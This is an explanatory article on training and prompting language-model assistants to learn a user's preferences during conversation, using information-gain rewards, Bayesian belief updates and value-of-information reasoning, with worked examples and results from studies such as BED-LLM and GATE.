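# Learning a user's preferences during conversation with information-gain rewards

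## What is an assistant trying to learn about its user, and what counts as a label?

Learning a user's preferences during conversation means finding out what a particular person wants from an assistant, such as a chatbot, while the assistant is talking to them. One way to train a language model to do this is to reward it whenever the user's reply makes it less uncertain about the user. Learning during the conversation is useful because most ways of personalising a language model need comparisons, ratings or a profile from each user beforehand, and a new user has supplied none of these.

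A language model teaching a pupil who learns best through stories can start on a hands-on activity straight away or first ask how the pupil likes to learn. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained teacher models for this situation, with another language model playing the pupil. In one published lesson, the teacher asks, the pupil says it likes stories and games, and the teacher tells a story about animal bookworms who travel through time. In another, the pupil gives a similar answer to a similar question, but the teacher replies that it prefers hands-on learning too and has the pupil make a playdough model of the circulatory system. The second pupil still calls it the best class ever, so a pupil's enthusiasm does not show whether the lesson suited it. Judging that requires knowing the pupil's learning style, which the researchers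 wrote into the pupil model's instructions but did not give to the teacher model.

### One reward for everybody

The teacher model is a policy, a rule that chooses the next utterance based on the conversation so far. A reward is a number that scores what the policy did, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to collect more reward. Nobody can write down a formula for a good conversation, so developers usually estimate the reward from human judgements. This approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) divides it into two phases. In the first, annotators compare pairs of responses and record which is better. Each record, such as "response A is better than response B", is a preference label, and developers fit a reward model to these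 labels. In the second, reinforcement learning trains the policy to score well with the reward model.

The fit usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers A to B is σ(r(A) − r(B)). Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The reward depends on the answer but not on the annotator. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, give the simplest case: one user prefers a formal answer, another prefers a casual one, and the fitted rewards of the two answers are about equal. If 70% of annotators prefer the formal answer, the best fit sets the difference in reward to ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and a policy that maximises this reward writes formally to everyone, including the 30% who prefer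 the casual answer. More labels of the same sort only make the estimate of 0.85 more precise.

Poddar and colleagues measured the effect of averaging preferences across users with two simulated users, one who judged responses by helpfulness and one who judged them by honesty. A single reward model, built on the small language model GPT-2, predicted the users' choices 49.8% of the time, no better than a coin toss, while a model that first inferred which user it was dealing with reached 74.8%. Part of the gap comes from the test set, because the researchers had removed the pairs on which the two users agreed. In another of their datasets, where two users ranked four kinds of pet and disagreed only about the middle two, the single reward model was right 94.9% of the time. How much averaging lowers accuracy in practice therefore depends on how often an assistant's actual users disagree, which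 datasets built to contain disagreement can't show.

### The user as a hidden state

The teacher model is not given the user type, the hidden description of a user (tastes, traits, goals) that the best response depends on. In the lessons, the type has two possible values, stories or hands-on activities. In a second task by Wan and colleagues, fitness advice, every simulated user has 20 attributes, from injuries to pets, and a fixed rule uses five of them to choose one of eight exercise plans. The type is the plan that suits the user, and the other 15 attributes are distractors.

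A type matters when several responses are acceptable and only one is wanted. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, use the example of someone who asks for a drink to go with a sandwich. Iced tea, water and coffee all satisfy the request, and only an unmentioned preference for cold drinks rules out the coffee. The hidden information can also be what the user means. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, start from a user who asks for a company's operating loss carryforward when the table lists one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. In both examples, the right response depends on something the user hasn't said.

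Researchers describe this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. The state consists of the transcript, which the policy receives as input, and the user type, which is hidden. At each turn the policy produces an utterance, and the user's reply depends on their type. The reward also depends on the type, because the same lesson is worth more to one pupil than to another. Wan and colleagues assume that the type stays fixed throughout the conversation.

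The assistant can't observe the user's type, so it can at best hold a belief, which is a probability distribution over user types given the conversation so far. After each reply, the assistant can update this belief with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each type by the probability that a user of that type would have replied this way, then rescales the results to sum to one. An example with invented numbers shows why the choice of utterance matters. The teacher starts at 50% for each learning style. If it asks how the pupil likes to learn, nine in ten story-lovers would mention stories, but only one in ten other pupils would, so that answer raises the belief in "stories" to 90%. If it opens with the playdough instead, seven in ten story-lovers would say that sounds awesome, and so would eight in ten other pupils. That answer only lowers the belief in "stories" to 47%, so the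 teacher learns almost nothing from it.

The policy can use its belief to weigh each possible lesson. The two lessons look about equally good when the belief is at 47%, but the choice is easy at 90%. Asking a question uses up a turn, and any benefit comes later, through better choices. This benefit is hard to discover by training on the task's own reward (the extrinsic reward), because that reward often arrives only once, at the end, with no indication of which turn led to it. Researchers therefore add an intrinsic reward, usually given at every turn, for learning about the user.

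Nobody can list every possible reply with its probability, so Bayes' rule can't be applied exactly. Wan and colleagues instead used a user model, a separate language model that reads the conversation and outputs a probability for each type. Their user model was Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, which they prompted and left unchanged throughout training. Other methods have no user model. For example, the policy that Li and colleagues trained works from the transcript alone, without computing an explicit belief.

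The user is normally also a language model during training, because reinforcement learning requires more conversations than volunteers would be willing to have. This user simulator usually has a hidden profile. *Beyond expert users* (2026) describes the common method as prompting a model once with a persona and letting it improvise the whole conversation. The paper's own shopping task uses a stricter simulator, which keeps an explicit, growing record of the product features the shopper has a preference about and reveals at most five of them per turn. In both cases, someone has written a description of the user in advance, which is convenient for training but makes the word "label" ambiguous.

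### Methods that need the user's data first

The main alternative to learning during the conversation is to collect a little data from each user beforehand. In Poddar and colleagues' method, variational preference learning, an encoder network converts a few comparisons the user has already made into a distribution over a hidden vector that represents that user. The reward model then uses that vector to score responses. Poddar and colleagues compare the effort required of each user to answering two to eight questions from a survey.

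*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces reward factorisation, which treats each user's reward as a weighted sum of base reward functions that all users share. A new user's comparisons only have to determine the weights, and about ten are enough. After making 15 comparisons each, 28 volunteers preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

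Lee and colleagues refine the weighted sum by estimating each user as a distribution, which narrows as comparisons accumulate. They still need the comparisons.

A developer could reasonably prefer a short quiz of ten comparisons to an assistant that keeps probing. Wan and colleagues object that the quiz has to come before any personalised conversation can start, and that users change afterwards. A sentence from the user can also convey more than a choice between two responses. In the user study by Hyk and Saisubramanian, for example, a participant says to avoid caffeine after 2 pm. An assistant would need many comparisons to infer that rule.

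But a method that learns through conversation can still need labels. Hyk and Saisubramanian's system asks the user questions, writes the answers as rules in plain English ("Always serve drinks cold") and applies them without retraining. To detect wrong rules, it relies on the user to accept or reject each decision and to give the correct one after a rejection. In the experiments on datasets, stored correct answers replaced the user.

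### Four kinds of supervision

"Without labelled preference data" can mean quite different things, depending on who knows the truth about the user and whether training makes use of it. It helps to separate four levels of supervision:

1. Comparisons from each real user. The person judges responses, and the method learns from those judgements.
2. The hidden profile of a simulated user. No real person labels anything, but the reward checks the assistant's belief against the profile that the researchers gave to the simulator.
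3. A known correct answer. A dataset supplies the right answer or the user's true goal, and the reward measures whether the user's reply made it more probable.
4. No label. The reward depends only on quantities that the models compute for themselves, such as how certain the belief has become.

Most published methods for learning about a user in conversation rely on a simulated user's profile or a known correct answer. A reward that checks a belief against the user's true type or a known answer is a grounded reward. Wan and colleagues use the profile for their accuracy-based rewards. Their user model guesses the pupil's learning style, and the reward rises with the probability it gives to the true one. Li and colleagues use known answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) does too, and its reward for a question is the rise in the log-probability of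 the user's true goal after the user answers.

Li and colleagues use annotation in three places. Their reward requires the correct answer, a bonus at the end of the conversation requires a label that marks the original question as ambiguous or clear, and the simulated user's prompt states the true intent. The ambiguity label matters, since without the bonus the trained model asked for clarification on far fewer of the ambiguous questions.

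The distinction between a profile and a known answer is blurry. In *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 reads a simulated user's persona and writes an ideal response to that user's request. A smaller model, which doesn't see the persona, holds ten conversations with the simulated user, and the researchers train it on the one that makes the ideal response most probable. The persona is the label, but it affects training only through the ideal response. Anything in a conversation that makes that response more probable therefore counts as progress, even if it isn't specific to the user. When the researchers had the wrong persona answer the questions, the ideal response still became more probable from one round of training to the next, although its probability stayed well below the level reached with the right persona. They attribute the increase to overlap between the personas.

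Training with no label at all is hard to find. Wan and colleagues also tried ungrounded rewards, which, according to their project page, depend only on the user model's certainty and not on the user's true type. But the same training runs included an extrinsic reward from a model fitted to a language model's preference comparisons, and the simulated pupil's prompt still contained its learning style. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards the policy when the user's reply changes the probability of the policy's next action, which requires neither a profile nor a correct answer. However, it combines this reward with one for task success, which must be measured against some standard. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) is a better candidate. Its method chooses questions using a stand-in model of the user and has no access to the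 simulator that plays the user in the tests.

Real comparisons are also scarce. Shenfeld and colleagues needed many users to judge the same pairs of responses, but found that most available datasets lack this, so they used language models to simulate users in much of their work. The base reward functions used in the trial with 28 volunteers came from these simulated users, so a method designed to learn from people's own comparisons may have learned mostly from synthetic ones.

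A trained assistant can still talk to a user whose type is unknown, because the reward is needed only during training and the policy afterwards needs only the conversation. But a grounded reward can't be used to train the assistant further on real users, because nobody has recorded their types.

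## How is a gain in information about a user measured?

A reward for learning about a user has to compare the belief about the user before a reply with the belief after it and express the change as a single number. Under ideal conditions, most of the formulas for doing this agree on average, but they can give different values for a particular reply, even values with opposite signs. Policies trained with different formulas can therefore learn different behaviors.

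In the lesson example, when the pupil mentions stories, the teacher's belief moves from 0.5 for each learning style to 0.9 for "stories" and 0.1 for "hands-on". Below, b(u) and b′(u) are the probabilities of type u before and after the reply.

### Entropy and divergence

The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon's entropy:

H(b) = −Σ b(u) ln b(u)

The quantity −ln b(u) measures how surprising it would be to learn that the type is u, and entropy is the average of this surprise over all types. Entropy is zero when one type has all the probability, and largest when every type is equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Papers that use base 2 report bits, and one bit is 0.693 nats. The teacher's entropy falls by 0.368 nats, from 0.693 at the start to 0.325 after the reply.

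Entropy describes one belief at a time. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two beliefs directly:

D(b′‖b) = Σ b′(u) ln(b′(u)/b(u))

This measure takes the logarithm of the factor by which each type's probability changed, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities. It is zero if the belief stays the same and positive otherwise. For the pupil's reply it is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, which is also 0.368. The two measures match here only because the teacher began with equal probabilities.

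Now suppose the pupil's next reply points the other way and the teacher's belief returns to 0.5/0.5. Entropy goes back up, so a reward for reducing it is −0.368. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or +0.511. A reward based on the divergence is therefore positive when the belief changes in either direction, and in this example it is larger for the loss of confidence than for the gain. Over the two replies, which leave the teacher with the belief it started with, the entropy rewards add up to zero and the divergence rewards to 0.879.

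The teacher may have learned something from the reply even though it became less certain. *Learning is not the same as gaining information* (2008) gives a similar example, in which a treatment's response rate is higher than a statistician's prior belief suggests. The data leave the statistician less certain but closer to the truth, which the post counts as learning. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, goes further and requires any measure of the information in an observation to be non-negative. He argues that an observation that overturns a belief is valuable feedback because it may show that the prior belief was concentrated in the wrong place. The divergence meets this requirement, but the fall in entropy does not, because it is negative when an observation increases uncertainty.

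That argument is good for a scientist interpreting a result but weaker for a reward, because a policy has some control over how often the belief changes, and the divergence doesn't measure whether the final belief is correct.

### What a question is expected to reveal

Before asking, the teacher doesn't know which reply it will get, so it has to judge a question by an average over the possible replies. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed such a measure, built on Shannon's work, for comparing scientific experiments. Applied to a question x with possible replies y, it gives the expected information gain:

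EIG(x) = H(b) − Σ p(y) H(b_y)

Here p(y) is the probability of reply y under the teacher's current belief, and b_y is the belief after that reply. The formula gives the expected reduction in entropy from the reply.

This is the same quantity as the mutual information between the user's type and the reply:

I(U;Y) = Σ p(u,y) ln(p(u,y)/(p(u)p(y)))

The sum runs over all pairs of a type and a reply. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero when the reply is statistically independent of the type. Gureckis Lab's *A Note About Negative Information* (2021) explains that negative information can arise only for a single change of belief.

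The expected divergence is equal to the expected information gain too, provided that the beliefs follow Bayes' rule. To see this, average D(b_y‖b) over the replies and split the logarithm:

Σ p(y) D(b_y‖b) = Σ p(y) Σ b_y(u) ln b_y(u) − Σ [Σ p(y) b_y(u)] ln b(u)

The part before the minus sign is the negative of the expected entropy after the reply. The square bracket is the average of the beliefs the teacher might hold after the reply. Under Bayes' rule, this average equals the present belief b(u), because the teacher cannot expect in advance to be persuaded in a particular direction. The remaining part, including its minus sign, is therefore H(b), and the total is the expected fall in entropy.

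A second question to the pupil shows both the agreement on average and the disagreement on single replies. The teacher's belief in "stories" is 0.9. The teacher asks another question as reliable as the first, so nine in ten pupils of either type would name the style that suits them. The two answers are independent given the pupil's type.

| Reply | Probability | Belief in "stories" afterwards | Fall in entropy | Divergence |
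|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions stories | 0.82 | 0.988 | 0.259 | 0.066 |
| Mentions hands-on work | 0.18 | 0.500 | −0.368 | 0.511 |
| Average | | 0.900 | 0.146 | 0.146 |

The two measures score each reply differently, but their average scores are identical. The reply the teacher expected scores about four times as high on the entropy measure as on the other. The unexpected reply gets a negative score on the entropy measure and the highest score on the other.

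Expected information gain can also be calculated from the replies, as the entropy of the reply minus the average entropy it would still have if the pupil's type were known. An unpredictable reply can therefore be uninformative. For example, both types of pupil welcome the playdough activity about equally often. If the teacher opens with it, the reply has an entropy of 0.562 nats, but 0.556 of that would remain if the teacher knew the pupil's type. The expected gain is less than 0.007 nats, compared with 0.368 for asking how the pupil likes to learn.

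*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same point with the game of 20 Questions, in which a player identifies a hidden person by asking questions. In its example, which uses illustrative values rather than measurements, the answer to whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has an entropy of 0.89 bits. Knowing who the person is would only reduce this to 0.88 bits, so the question is expected to gain about 0.01 bits. Asking whether the person is European is expected to gain 0.80 bits, because the candidates divide almost evenly and each one's answer is nearly certain. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) applies the formula to choosing which two clips of behaviour a person should compare. The gain is high when each hypothesis about the person's preferences gives a confident prediction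 and these predictions conflict.

### Checking the belief against the truth

None of the measures so far depends on the pupil's true type. Wan and colleagues use one that does, accuracy, which is the probability that the teacher gives to the true type. If the pupil is a story-lover, accuracy rises by 0.40 after the first reply, from 0.5 to 0.9, and its logarithm rises by 0.588. If the pupil prefers hands-on work and mentioned stories only because a favourite book came to mind, accuracy falls by 0.40 and its logarithm falls by 1.609. The entropy falls by 0.368 in both cases.

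Wan and colleagues compared six intrinsic rewards built from these quantities. In the table below, u* is the true type and γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later amounts. The worked values use γ = 1. In cells with two numbers, the first is for a story-lover and the second is for a hands-on pupil. The table omits any constant offset from the two rewards for a level.

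| Reward | Formula | Belief in "stories" rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | Belief returns to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | b′(u*) | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Differential accuracy | γb′(u*) − b(u*) | +0.40 / −0.40 | −0.40 / +0.40 |
| Differential log accuracy | γ ln b′(u*) − ln b(u*) | +0.588 / −1.609 | −0.588 / +1.609 |
| Negative entropy | −H(b′) | −0.325 | −0.693 |
| Differential entropy | H(b) − γH(b′) | +0.368 | −0.368 |
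| Divergence | D(b′‖b) | +0.368 | +0.511 |

The accuracy rewards are grounded because their formulas contain u*, and they score a confident mistake lower than a confident success. The rewards based on entropy and divergence are ungrounded, and they give a mistaken teacher the same score as a correct one. Differential entropy even penalises the correction of a mistake. When the hands-on pupil's second reply brings the belief back to 0.5, the teacher is closer to the truth but receives −0.368.

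A differential reward measures the change in a quantity between turns rather than its level at each turn. If the teacher reaches an accuracy of 0.9 on a story-lover in one turn and learns nothing in the next four, the accuracy reward gives 0.9 five times, for a total of 4.5. Differential accuracy gives 0.40 once. With γ = 1, the differential rewards over a conversation add up to the final value minus the initial one, so changes that return the quantity to an earlier value add nothing to the total. The divergence also compares successive beliefs, but it isn't the difference between two values of one quantity, and its rewards from different turns never cancel each other.

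With a discount below 1, a turn that changes nothing no longer scores zero. At γ = 0.95 and a correct belief of 0.9, such a turn scores −0.045 under differential accuracy but +0.016 under differential entropy. These small scores follow from the form required by potential-based shaping, a way to add rewards without changing which policy is best.

Duersch and Catanach (2019), in *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief*, connect the grounded and ungrounded measures through one formula:

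Σ r(u) ln(b′(u)/b(u))

Here r is the belief used to take the average. If r is the teacher's own new belief, the formula gives the divergence, 0.368. If r puts all its probability on the true type, the formula gives the change in log accuracy, +0.588 or −1.609. The divergence can therefore be read as the teacher's own estimate of how much its log accuracy has improved, and the quality of that estimate depends on how accurate the teacher's new belief is. Duersch and Catanach hold that the divergence is the right measure just after an observation but must be recalculated when better evidence arrives. They regard a fall in entropy as a difference in uncertainty, not as information gained. However, in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) define information gain as the fall in entropy.

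Duersch and Catanach use a program that recognises handwritten digits to demonstrate the effect of recalculating. The program started with equal probabilities for all ten digits, then gave a 95.2% probability that one image showed a zero. The researchers had deliberately labelled the image as a three. The divergence between the starting belief and the prediction was 3.02 bits, whichever label they used. The measure that takes the label into account was −7.11 bits with the wrong label and +3.25 bits with the correct one. A large negative value can therefore result from a bad prediction or a bad label. The same ambiguity applies to a grounded reward for a conversational assistant, because the reward is only as reliable as the recorded user type.

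### Beliefs that don't follow Bayes' rule

If the teacher's beliefs are correct and follow Bayes' rule, the average change in log accuracy also equals the expected information gain. For the second question it is 0.146 nats, the same as for entropy and divergence. In that case, a grounded reward would differ little on average from these two ungrounded ones, and the recorded user types would be unnecessary.

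Language models don't meet this condition reliably. Choudhury and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when given the earlier questions and answers in its prompt, regularly proposed hypotheses that those answers had ruled out. It also became overconfident too early, and both problems grew as the conversation went on. A more fundamental problem is that asking a language model for a hypothesis and then for an answer implies different joint probabilities from asking in the reverse order. Choudhury and colleagues therefore discard hypotheses that conflict with the conversation and give equal probability to those that remain.

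As an extreme case, suppose a user model raises its probability for "stories" from 0.5 to 0.9 whatever the pupil replies, and half of all pupils are story-lovers. The update contains no information about the pupil, but differential entropy and divergence still give a reward of 0.368 every time. Differential accuracy averages zero, because it gives 0.40 for story-lovers and −0.40 for the other pupils. Differential log accuracy averages −0.511.

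The two grounded rewards, accuracy and log accuracy, differ in how they score overconfidence. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.6 for "stories". A user model that outputs 0.6 has an expected accuracy of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, but one that outputs 1 has an expected accuracy of 0.6, so exaggeration raises the score. Expected log accuracy is highest when the model outputs 0.6. If it outputs 1, its expected log accuracy is minus infinity, because four times in ten it gives the true type a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The drawback of log accuracy is that a single confident error can dominate the reward for a whole conversation.

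Hartmann and colleagues reward a question by its expected information gain rather than by the individual reply, so the second question to the pupil would earn 0.146 whichever answer came back. They prefer this to rewarding a rise in the probability of the correct answer, because a change in that single number may not reflect a real gain in information. An informative question can even lower the probability if the reply is unlucky. For example, one story-lover in ten would answer the second question in a way that takes the belief from 0.9 back to 0.5. But in their system the model being trained also proposes the possible answers and estimates how likely each reply is. This part of the reward is therefore ungrounded, and they combine it with a separate reward for guessing correctly.

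### When information is worth having

Lindley intended his measure for experiments done to gain knowledge, not to reach decisions. An assistant usually has to decide something, such as which lesson to teach, and some information is useless for that decision.

The value of information is the improvement in the best decision that the assistant can expect from hearing the reply. If V(a,u) is the worth of action a to a user of type u, then:

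VOI = Σ p(y) max_a Σ b_y(u)V(a,u) − max_a Σ b(u)V(a,u)

The term before the minus sign is the expected value of the best action chosen after the reply, and the term after it is the expected value of the best action chosen without the reply. Suppose a suitable lesson is worth 1 to the pupil and an unsuitable one 0. Without asking anything, the teacher can expect 0.5. After asking how the pupil likes to learn, it can expect 0.9, so the value of the question is 0.4. The question is worth asking if the loss from using up a turn is less than 0.4.

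The second question has no value, even though its expected information gain is 0.146 nats. If the pupil mentions stories again, the teacher tells a story, as it would have done anyway. If the pupil mentions hands-on work, the belief returns to 0.5/0.5, and a story is still as good as anything else. The expected worth is 0.82 × 0.988 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.9, the same as before the question.

A question can remove far more uncertainty than this and still be useless. Suppose one of the distractor attributes in Wan and colleagues' fitness task has two equally common values and is unrelated to the rest of the profile. Learning the user's value removes 0.693 nats of uncertainty, the maximum for a two-valued trait, but doesn't change any recommendation.

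A question can also be valuable even though it gains little information. Suppose 2% of users have a knee injury that makes running dangerous. Asking about the injury gains only 0.098 nats on average, because the answer is nearly always no. Suppose also that swimming is worth 8 to every user, while running is worth 10 to a healthy user and −200 to an injured one. If the assistant can't ask, it should recommend swimming, which is worth 8. If it can ask, it can recommend running to the healthy 98% and swimming to the rest, for an average of 9.96. The question about the knee is therefore worth 1.96, but an assistant that ranked its questions by entropy would ask about the irrelevant trait first.

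The term "value of information" doesn't always have this meaning. Shin and colleagues use it for two estimates of how useful a comparison would be, the information gain and the amount of disagreement among several reward models. Neither estimate depends on whether the answer would change a decision.

Information and value coincide in one special case, when the decision is which probability distribution to report and the payoff is logarithmic. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, credit the statistician José Bernardo with showing that Lindley's measure is the expected utility of an experiment in this case. Expected information gain is thus the right objective for an assistant that has to state its beliefs about the user, but an approximation for one that has to pick a lesson.

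There is still a case for using entropy when nobody knows which decisions will follow. Ginebra describes David Blackwell's condition for one experiment to be at least as useful as another for every possible decision. It must be possible to simulate the second experiment's result by adding random noise to the first's. For example, a pupil's answer heard clearly is at least as useful as the same answer heard over a bad phone line. But most pairs of questions don't meet this condition, and for those pairs any single score, including entropy, favours some decisions over others.

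A developer can also narrow the gap by choosing what the belief is about. If each of the 20 fitness attributes had two equally likely, unrelated values, the full profile would contain 13.9 nats of uncertainty, while the choice among eight plans contains at most ln 8, or 2.08 nats. Wan and colleagues define the belief over the plans, so a question about an attribute irrelevant to that choice should earn no reward if the user model works properly. This works because they know the eight plans in advance, so it doesn't carry over directly to a general-purpose chatbot, which has no such list.

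## How can an assistant choose informative questions without being retrained?

An assistant can calculate expected information gain during the conversation. It drafts several questions, estimates how much the answer to each would reveal about the user, and asks the one with the highest estimate. The language model doesn't change, so nobody has to collect preference labels or design a training reward.

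The calculation helps because language models can write sensible questions but choose poorly among them. In *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023) gave GPT-4 a list of six phone cases and had it ask yes/no questions to find the one a customer wanted. Three well-chosen questions are always enough for this list, but GPT-4 took five. After learning that the case was plastic and fitted an iPhone, it asked whether it was blue, then green, then red.

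### One round by hand

The assistant repeats the same steps at every turn:

1. The language model proposes several candidate questions, given the conversation so far.
2. It writes descriptions of several people who could have given the answers so far. Each description is a hypothesis about the user's type.
3. For every question and every hypothetical user, it estimates the probability of each answer.
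4. A short program uses these probabilities to calculate each question's expected information gain.
5. The assistant asks the question with the highest score.
6. It updates its belief with the user's answer.

Suppose a film assistant has two questions it could ask and considers four possible users equally likely. The first four rows of the table give made-up probabilities that each user would answer "yes" to each question.

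| | "Do you enjoy being scared?" | "Do you mostly watch films at weekends?" |
|---|---|---|
| Horror fan | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Slapstick fan | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Costume-drama fan | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Documentary fan | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average probability of "yes" | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the answer (nats) | 0.611 | 0.693 |
| Average entropy if the user were known | 0.325 | 0.683 |
| Expected information gain | 0.286 | 0.010 |

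The answer about weekends is harder to predict, but knowing the user would make it only slightly easier, so the assistant asks about being scared. By Bayes' rule, a "yes" raises the probability that the user is the horror fan from 0.25 to 0.75. A "no" lowers it to 0.04 and leaves each of the others at 0.32.

The user contributes only the final answer, and the numbers all come from the language model's guesses about people. A model that poorly predicts how horror fans talk will therefore choose poor questions and draw wrong conclusions from the replies.

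### An early version in a web shop

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested this idea on 150 shopping tasks. In each task, GPT-4 plays a customer who wants one of ten products of the same kind, such as HDMI cables. The customer's prompt includes the wanted product, and the customer answers only "yes" or "no". The assistant, also GPT-4, starts by treating all ten products as equally likely and compares eight questions at each turn. For each question, it predicts a definite yes or no for every product, so the customer's answer eliminates the products that don't fit. When the predicted answers are certain, the best question is the one that splits the remaining products most evenly.

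After two or more questions, the entropy method found the wanted product more often than either GPT-4 prompted to act as a seller or ReAct, a prompt that makes the model reason in writing before it asks. Its results after three questions were better than theirs after four. It also did better when a wrong product earned partial credit for resembling the right one. Saving one question matters here because three yes/no answers can distinguish at most eight products, so any method needs at least four questions to reliably identify one of ten.

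The test made accurate beliefs unusually easy to reach. GPT-4 predicted the customer's answers with the same prompt it used to play the customer, so the predictions were almost guaranteed to match. All three methods used the same predictions to pick a product at the end, so the comparison between their questions is fair. With a real customer, though, a single unexpected answer could permanently eliminate the right product.

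### BED-LLM

BED-LLM, the method of Choudhury and colleagues, drops two of these simplifications. It predicts a probability for each answer, and it needs no list of possible targets. In its main test, the game of 20 Questions, the questioner is told only that the target is an animal, a celebrity or a thing, and has to generate the candidates itself.

Its estimate of expected information gain follows the film table, with N sampled hypotheses θ₁ to θ_N in place of the four users:

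EIG(x) ≈ H[p̂(y)] − (1/N) Σ H[p(y | θₙ, x)]

Here p(y | θₙ, x) is the predicted probability of answer y to question x if hypothesis θₙ is true, and p̂(y) is the average of these predictions. Where possible, the method reads the probabilities directly from the language model's output scores, because sampling answers and counting them would add random error. Reading them directly requires a short list of possible answers, so all the questions are yes/no or multiple-choice. The estimate needs few hypotheses. In one game, using 10 hypotheses gave the same ranking of five candidate questions as using 85.

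The formula uses the language model to predict how a known user would answer. One could instead have the model infer the user from each possible answer and measure the uncertainty of that inference. Choudhury and colleagues advise against this when the hypothesis about the user is more complex than the answer. A model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" can be a reasonable measure of uncertainty, but its probability for a particular paragraph about someone's taste in films mostly reflects the wording.

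A separate procedure keeps the hypotheses consistent with past answers:

- The model writes a varied list of candidates in one go. When the researchers instead requested one name at a time, 200 times, the replies were mostly the same few famous people, such as Vincent van Gogh.
- The method checks each candidate against every earlier question and rejects it if the model gives the recorded answer a probability below 0.2. For example, GPT-4o-mini proposed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks after learning that the person was male, and the filter removed both.
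- Candidates from the previous turn stay on the list if they also fit the newest answer.
- All the survivors get equal probability.

This filter is cruder than Bayes' rule. If the film assistant hears "yes" to being scared, the filter rejects every user except the horror fan, because the other three each had a 0.1 probability of giving that answer. The horror fan's probability becomes 1, whereas Bayes' rule gives 0.75. New hypotheses must also fit every past answer, so one careless reply could exclude the right user for the rest of the conversation.

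The filter nevertheless accounts for much of the method's success. Choudhury and colleagues tested six language models on three sets of 100 targets. The table below shows their published success rates, averaged over all 18 combinations of model and set. The last column gives the time one model, Qwen2.5-72B, took to play all 100 animal games.

| Method | Average success | Time |
|---|---|---|
| BED-LLM | 70.7% | 2 h 29 min |
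| Picks the question whose answer is least predictable | 57.6% | 2 h 46 min |
| Splits the candidates most evenly, assuming definite answers | 55.4% | 2 h 31 min |
| Infers the target from each possible answer | 42.2% | 41 h 14 min |
| Plain prompting with written reasoning | 39.5% | 35 min |
| Model picks from the candidate questions by its own judgement | 38.6% | 45 min |
| Plain prompting | 30.3% | 26 min |
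| BED-LLM without the filter | 26.8% | 3 h 11 min |

BED-LLM beat plain prompting in all 18 combinations. The average gain was 40 percentage points, slightly more than the 37.4 stated in the paper's introduction. Without the filter, the method did worse on average than plain prompting, so a calculation based on incoherent beliefs can be worse than no calculation. Ignoring the second term of the formula lowered performance by 13 points. In games extended to 50 questions with Qwen2.5-72B, BED-LLM stayed ahead after every question, but the other methods narrowed the gap. Part of its benefit is therefore that it needs fewer questions, which matters when users have patience for only a few.

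Learning someone's film preferences is closer to an assistant's real work than playing 20 Questions. Choudhury and colleagues took the film ratings of 200 real people and had OpenAI's o3 model write a paragraph about each person's taste. A language model with this paragraph in its prompt then played the user. The questioner asked five multiple-choice questions, always with "none of the above" as an option, and recommended ten films after each answer. The model playing the user rated the recommendations from 1 to 5. Plain prompting came closer to BED-LLM than it had in 20 Questions, but BED-LLM's recommendations still scored higher. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer did no better than plain prompting.

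In some runs, the same language model played both the questioner and the user, which made the user's answers easier to predict than a person's would be, so other runs paired different models. BED-LLM kept its advantage in 20 Questions, and in the film task its advantage was clearest when the two models came from different families. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that either model answers as a person would.

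### Trials with people

A developer can also prompt a model to interview the user and let it choose the questions. Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues (2023) call this generative active task elicitation (GATE) in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. The model asks open questions or invents borderline cases for the user to judge, and uses the transcript to predict what the user wants. Piriyakulkij and colleagues classify such methods as needing no data about the task but not optimising how informative their questions are.

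In GATE's preregistered experiments (the researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance), participants answered a model's questions about what content they would like, moral judgements and what makes an email address valid. Their answers were often more informative than instructions they wrote or examples they labelled. They also said that answering took less effort and that the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of. This is good evidence for asking questions, but it doesn't show whether calculating information gain would have produced better ones.

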